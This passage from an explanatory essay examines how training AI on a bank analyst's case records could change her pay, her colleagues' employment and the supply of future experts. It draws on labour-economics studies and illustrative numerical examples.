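Competition law may also determine who can bargain as a group. In the United States, independent sellers who agree on a price risk prosecution for price-fixing, while employees can bargain jointly over pay through a union. Marta and her colleagues could therefore demand a common price for their records more safely than the freelance lawyers and accountants whom AI companies hire to produce such records.

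## What happens to experts' jobs and pay

Critics warn at the end of premise 5 that training on Marta's records may leave her worse off, because the bank no longer needs her as much. The wage formula used so far treats her job as one block of work, which the AI can do partly or wholly without her. But a job consists of many tasks, and AI usually takes over only some of them. Her pay can rise or fall depending on which tasks are left.

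### Easy alerts and hard alerts

Suppose Marta handles 16 easy alerts a day, worth €10 each to the bank, and two hard ones, worth €120 each. An easy alert takes her 15 minutes and a hard one two hours, so each kind takes up half of her eight-hour day. Her work is worth €400 a day, and she earns €200 of that under the even split assumed earlier. The bank has 200 analysts with the same job.

If AI handles the easy alerts, she can clear four hard ones a day, worth €480, and her half is €240. If AI handles the hard alerts instead, she can clear 32 easy ones a day, worth €320, and her half is €160. Her pay would probably fall below that, because anyone with a month's training could then do her job, perhaps for €110 a day.

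| | Before | AI takes the easy alerts | AI takes the hard alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta's day | 16 easy, 2 hard | 4 hard | 32 easy |
| Value to the bank | €400 | €480 | €320 |
| Her pay | €200 | €240 | €160, falling towards €110 |
| Who else could do the job | Experienced analysts | The better experienced analysts | Almost anyone |
| Analysts needed for the same alerts | 200 | 100 | 100 |

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, built a theory of wages on this difference. In their model, a worker must be able to do every task in the job that machines don't do, and anyone who can do a difficult task can also do the easier ones. Automating the hardest tasks lets less skilled people in, which lowers pay and raises employment. Automating the simpler tasks leaves work that is harder on average, so fewer people qualify and those who do can earn more.

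Their main example is two kinds of American clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting software did the basic bookkeeping and left people to resolve discrepancies and other problems. Between 1980 and 2018 the number of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, and their average hourly pay rose, after inflation, from $13.07 to $18.17. For inventory clerks, computers did the pricing and tracking, which had taken some training, and left the counting and stocking. The number of inventory clerks rose from about 540,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

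To test the idea on 303 occupations, Autor and Thompson compared official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They judged how much expertise a task required by the vocabulary of its description, since descriptions of specialised work use rare words that belong to one field. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) reports that wages rose by 18% for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's expertise requirements. Early evidence from generative AI weakly supports the same pattern. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey of job postings in 39 countries, in which jobs whose lower-skill tasks were exposed to AI offered slightly higher wages in the two and a half years after ChatGPT appeared.

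The theory fits Marta's pay better than her colleagues' jobs. It assumes that when an occupation's output gets cheaper, customers buy a lot more of it. The number of alerts depends mainly on the bank's rules, so in the table the bank needs half as many analysts whichever kind of alert the AI handles. The bank might lower its thresholds and investigate more payments, but it doesn't have to. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen partly because employers had all the bookkeeping they wanted.

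A model trained on the bank's files would probably handle the easy alerts first, because the files contain thousands of closed alerts like the café's and few real launderers. An analyst as experienced as Marta could then have a better-paid job, provided she is among the hundred analysts who are still employed.

### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five kinds by how they affect the value of workers' skill. The second column lists their examples, and the third applies the five kinds to Marta's bank.

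| Kind | Example | At the bank | Value of existing skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | A search tool replaces leafing through customer files | Up or down, since more output can lower its price |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper | A faster search tool | Up or down, for the same reason |
| Automation | A robot that installs cables | A model that closes alerts alone | Down |
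| Expertise-levelling | A fingertip sensor lets a medical technician measure blood oxygen, which used to take a laboratory | An assistant suggests to a trainee what Marta would ask | Up for the trainee, often down for Marta |
| New-task-creating | Fibre-optic networks, which electricians had to learn to install | Detecting customers whose identity documents AI has forged | Up, for those who learn the new work |

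They count only technology that creates new tasks as clearly good for workers, since every other kind can lower somebody's pay. The bank could use Marta's records for two of the other kinds. It could train a model that closes alerts by itself, or build an assistant that advises trainees, like the one in the customer-support study.

Expertise levelling happens when a tool lets less skilled workers perform nearly as well as experts. It can lower Marta's pay even though nobody automates her job. Suppose a trainee produces €260 of work a day and accepts €120 in pay, which leaves the bank €140. Marta produces €400, so the bank earns more from her than from the trainee as long as she is paid less than €260, and her current pay of €200 is safe. With the assistant, the trainee produces €360, which leaves the bank €240. The bank then earns more from Marta only if she is paid less than €160.

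Something similar happened to taxi drivers when ride-hailing apps replaced their knowledge of the streets. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States grew by about 60% between 2000 and 2018, while their earnings fell relative to other workers'. The newcomers, many of whom would otherwise have had worse jobs, came to outnumber the drivers who were made worse off.

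Acemoglu and colleagues argue that firms aim automation at workers who earn more than they could elsewhere. Suppose Marta's bank pays her €200 a day, she could earn €150 in another job, and an AI that does all her work costs €170. The bank saves €30 a day by replacing her, and she loses €50. Together they lose €20 a day, but the bank makes the decision. If it had paid her only €150, it would have had no reason to buy the AI.

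### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence on jobs since ChatGPT comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million American employees each month from January 2021 to June 2026, at firms that used the payroll company ADP throughout. They ranked occupations by how far language models could help with or take over their tasks, and divided the ranking into five groups.

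Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% even in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The exposed jobs therefore employ 19% fewer young people than if they had kept pace with the others (89 rather than 110 for every 100 in 2022). The gap was 15% a year earlier.

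Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, but young people already in those jobs did not leave or lose them more often than others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Base pay barely changed, though the records leave out bonuses and overtime. The declines in employment were largest in occupations where, according to Anthropic's usage data, people mostly hand tasks over to its model Claude. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly use Claude for help.

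If these declines come from AI, they don't fit premise 5 very well. The critics say employers take know-how from experienced workers and then need them less. But experienced workers have kept their jobs so far, and the people who lost out are mainly those no employer hired, who had no recorded decisions to train on.

Several economists doubt that AI is the cause. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* points out that different measures of exposure to AI give conflicting results, and that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, as interest rates rose. It also warns against relying on companies' own explanations, because blaming layoffs on AI makes a chief executive look better than admitting to having hired too many people after the pandemic.

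Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer part of this. Exposed occupations boomed in 2020 and then shrank, but by November 2022 they were roughly back to where they had been in 2018 and 2019 relative to other jobs. Young workers' employment in them then fell about 17 percentage points further. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates leaves the result almost unchanged.

Education is a bigger problem for these findings. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the gap between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 percentage points to nine. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge colleges teach. In a large government survey, the gap was only two points by 2024, and could be zero, compared with 13 in the payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the gap but don't claim to have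 shown that AI caused it.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) report that unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026 did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. This result and the previous one can both be right, because a graduate who fails to get an analyst's job and takes one in a less exposed field counts as employed, and such jobs grew in the payroll data.

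### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

If AI were replacing juniors, one would expect the firms that use it to have cut back on them most. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) checked this in Denmark with a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The survey covered 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, financial advisers and customer support, and Statistics Denmark linked it to official records of everyone's pay and hours. The study compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release, and did the same for workplaces.

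The Danish study found no effect on earnings or hours, with estimates precise enough to rule out an average effect above 2%. This held even for people who used chatbots daily or reported large gains in productivity. Employment of young people in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, reports a similar result for France. Permanent hires of young people fell more in exposed occupations, but total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

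AI could still have reduced hiring at firms that expected to automate or were losing customers to rivals that already had. Firms that adopt AI may also be growing for other reasons, which would hide any job cuts. The Danish study's data end in December 2024, and AI agents that carry out whole tasks have spread since then. The study is good evidence that chatbots had little effect on pay in their first two years, but weak evidence about the effects of an agent trained on a bank's case files in 2026.

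One estimate of the effect on pay is gloomier. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and calculated that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in occupations where people used AI heavily, with no loss of jobs. The lowest earners lost the most, and the top earners did not lose significantly. Edlich and Slok put the cost at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or roughly $4,800 each. Both work for Apollo, an investment firm, and their result conflicts with the payroll data, which show changes in employment but not in base pay. Until someone reconciles the two, it is safer to call the effect on pay unknown than zero.

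### Customer support and compliance teams

Customer support is a good place to look for losses because workers' chats and calls are convenient training data. Humlum and Vestergaard included it among the 11 occupations in their Danish study, and they found no significant effect on chatbot users' earnings or hours in any of them.

By narrowing skill gaps between workers, AI could still move customer-support jobs from one country to another. The assistant in the customer-support study improved Filipino workers' written English more than Americans', which makes the Filipino workers closer substitutes for the American ones.

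There is much less public evidence about compliance jobs. Revolut and Nasdaq Verafin's early testers both moved their investigators to higher-risk cases, but PYMNTS gives no headcount for either. Analysts who "move to harder cases" may all still work there, as the phrase suggests, or half may have left, as in the example of the easy alerts. A company could settle the question by publishing how many investigators it had before and after the change.

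TikTok's content moderators in Berlin are the clearest case of workers who trained a system and then faced losing their jobs to it. Even in their case, AI was not the only cause, because outside contractors were to take over some of the work.

### Losses from AI and losses from the records

None of these studies can show whether training AI on workers' own records caused anyone to lose a job. They compare occupations that AI could affect with others, or firms that use AI with firms that don't. Under either method, a bank that bought a general model counts the same as one that trained a model on its own workers' records.

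The difference matters to the critics' argument. In the earlier example, a general model could already do some of Marta's work, so training on the bank's files caused only €20 of the €50 a day she lost.

Babina, He and Jiang (2026) provide indirect evidence that firms' own knowledge matters. In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, they trace the recent productivity gains from AI investment to knowledge specific to each firm, which its people build up by doing the work. But they measure investment by the number of AI-skilled employees and don't examine the effects on other workers' jobs.

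A large bank could run the test that is missing. It would assign branches at random to four groups and count the analysts two years later. With 100 analysts in each group at the start, the invented result might be:

| Branches' software | Analysts after two years |
|---|---|
| No new AI | 96 |
| A general model | 84 |
| The same model, trained on another bank's records | 80 |
| The same model, trained on these analysts' records | 78 |

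AI in general would eliminate 12 jobs, and training it on analysts' records would eliminate six more. Four of those six would be lost even if the staff withheld their own files, because the AI could still be trained on another bank's. The bank would have to keep the groups' systems separate, because using a model trained on one group's files in every branch would spoil the comparison. It should also track pay, because the analysts who remain may earn less.

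Few employers would volunteer for this, but a change in the law could produce something close to it. If Washington state restricts the use of workplace data for training, as Mary Fosse proposes, researchers could compare local employers there with similar ones in Oregon before and after the change. Employers in both states could still buy general models, so a gap that opened between the two groups would probably be due to training on workers' records. Researchers would have to leave out employers that operate in both states, because they would tend to train one model for both.

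### Where the next experts come from

Marta learned her job on the easy alerts that she could now do without. Autor and Thompson observe that the same task can be routine for one person and difficult for another. Proofreading, for example, is a side task for a professor but skilled work for an editorial assistant. A bank that automates the easy alerts makes an analyst's job harder on average and removes the part a beginner could do.

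*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which novices acquire skill by working with an expert. Each expert needs help with a fixed number of tasks and hires one novice for each task that machines don't do. If she needs help with ten tasks, she trains eight novices when machines do two of the tasks and three when machines do seven. In the model, sufficiently skilled experts automate everything they can because it is profitable.

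When a bank automates junior work and hires fewer juniors, the shortage of experts appears years later. Suppose Marta's bank has 100 experts who each stay 20 years, so five leave each year. Juniors take five years to become experts and half drop out before then, so the bank hires ten a year to keep the number steady. Then it automates the easy alerts and hires four a year. The bank still has 100 experts for the first five years, because the juniors already there keep qualifying. After that, it gains two experts a year and loses five, so it has 70 experts 15 years after the cut and 40 after 25 years.

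The bank would also record fewer expert decisions, though it would need new ones to keep its model up to date with new kinds of laundering. It would have fewer people able to check the alerts that the model closed. The bank could instead hire experts from other banks, but this wouldn't work if every bank did it. A bank that trains a junior for five years can lose her to a competitor, so every bank has some reason to leave the training to others.

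The fall in hiring of young workers fits the first step of this story, though it may have other causes. There is no evidence yet that expertise has declined, but on this timetable it is too early for any to exist.

AI may also help beginners learn faster, as the assistant did for newcomers in the customer-support study. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a tool that generates realistic faults for aircraft mechanics to practise on, as a flight simulator does for pilots. A bank could build a similar tool from the old alerts it already has. Trainees would get each alert without the verdict, ask for documents, and then see what Marta did. They would see more launderers in a month than she saw in a year, though they would not learn how to deal with an evasive customer on the telephone.

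### Learning a skill that can be copied

The other long-run worry is about people who could become experts and decide that it isn't worth the trouble. Suppose Marta is thinking of learning how launderers use fake trade in goods. It would cost her €6,000 in fees and free time, and raise her pay by €10 a day, or about €2,200 over a working year. She gets her money back in a little under three years. If the bank's model picks the skill up from her case files after one year and she loses the extra pay, she is €3,800 out of pocket. In general she gains only if

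g × T > c

where g is the yearly gain in pay, T the number of years before the model can replace the skill, and c the cost of learning it. Faster copying lowers T. Inventors had a similar problem before patents, since a rival could copy an invention without having paid to develop it.

The bank, however, gains more from the skill than it used to, because a model can apply it at all 200 desks, so it would make sense for the bank to pay for the course. This works for things that a course can teach, but it is harder for the judgement that people acquire by working carefully through difficult cases for years, which an employer can neither order nor easily measure. Marta could share in the gain if the bank promised her the higher pay for, say, four years whatever the model learned, which would bring T back above the point where learning the skill is worthwhile for her.

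There is little direct evidence on whether training AI on workers' decisions leads people to learn less. In the experiment by Cullen and colleagues, people who knew about the training said they would document less, but they weren't asked whether they would learn less. The payroll data are somewhat reassuring, because employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge. The skills that are slowest to be recorded still seem to pay, so people have a reason to learn them.

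### Harder cases, lower prices and new work

In the first worked example, losing the easy alerts raised Marta's pay by €40 a day, which supports the optimistic view. She might also like the job better, since few people enter the profession to close false alarms. But if the bank's 200 analysts did nothing but hard alerts, they could clear 800 a day, and the bank has 400. It would therefore need only 100 of them. If all 200 tried to stay, their bargaining position would be poor.

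Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) reach a related theoretical result in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*. In their model, AI widens the range of tasks people can do and replaces nobody, but pay still becomes more unequal if workers crowd into a narrow set of tasks. It therefore matters whether the analysts who stop handling easy alerts can spread out into different kinds of work.

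Lower prices help people who are not analysts. If checking a customer costs less, the bank can charge less, or accept small businesses that it used to turn away because investigating them cost more than they brought in. Customers spend some of the savings on other things, which creates jobs elsewhere. Analysts who lose their jobs get only the same benefit as other customers.

The best argument for optimism is that new kinds of work have offset automation before. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research in which more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialities that did not exist in 1940. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) find in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that new work adds jobs and also creates new kinds of expertise that command higher pay.

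Among chatbot users at Danish workplaces that promoted the tools, about 17% had already taken on new tasks, including checking the AI's output for quality and compliance. Employers surveyed for *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) expect oversight work to grow as routine office work shrinks, and name compliance among the fields where staff will need new skills. Criminals' use of AI also creates work. PYMNTS describes fraudsters who use AI to invent customers, with documents and photographs, and build up the fake customers' credit records for months before stealing anything.

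The amount of new work is less encouraging. If AI closed the bank's 3,200 easy alerts a day and analysts thoroughly reinvestigated 2% of them, at two hours each, the reinvestigations would employ 16 people, but the same change would remove the need for 100. Investigating fraud by invented customers might employ many more, but nobody knows how many, or how soon AI will do that work too.

New work also tends to go to people other than those who lost the old work. Acemoglu and colleagues report that after 1980 automation particularly displaced American production and clerical workers, while most of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often required more education. Analysts are better placed to move into new work than typists were, because overseeing a model that judges alerts takes much the same knowledge as judging them. Marta already has that knowledge, but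 someone who would have joined the bank this year to learn it on the easy alerts has less to offer.
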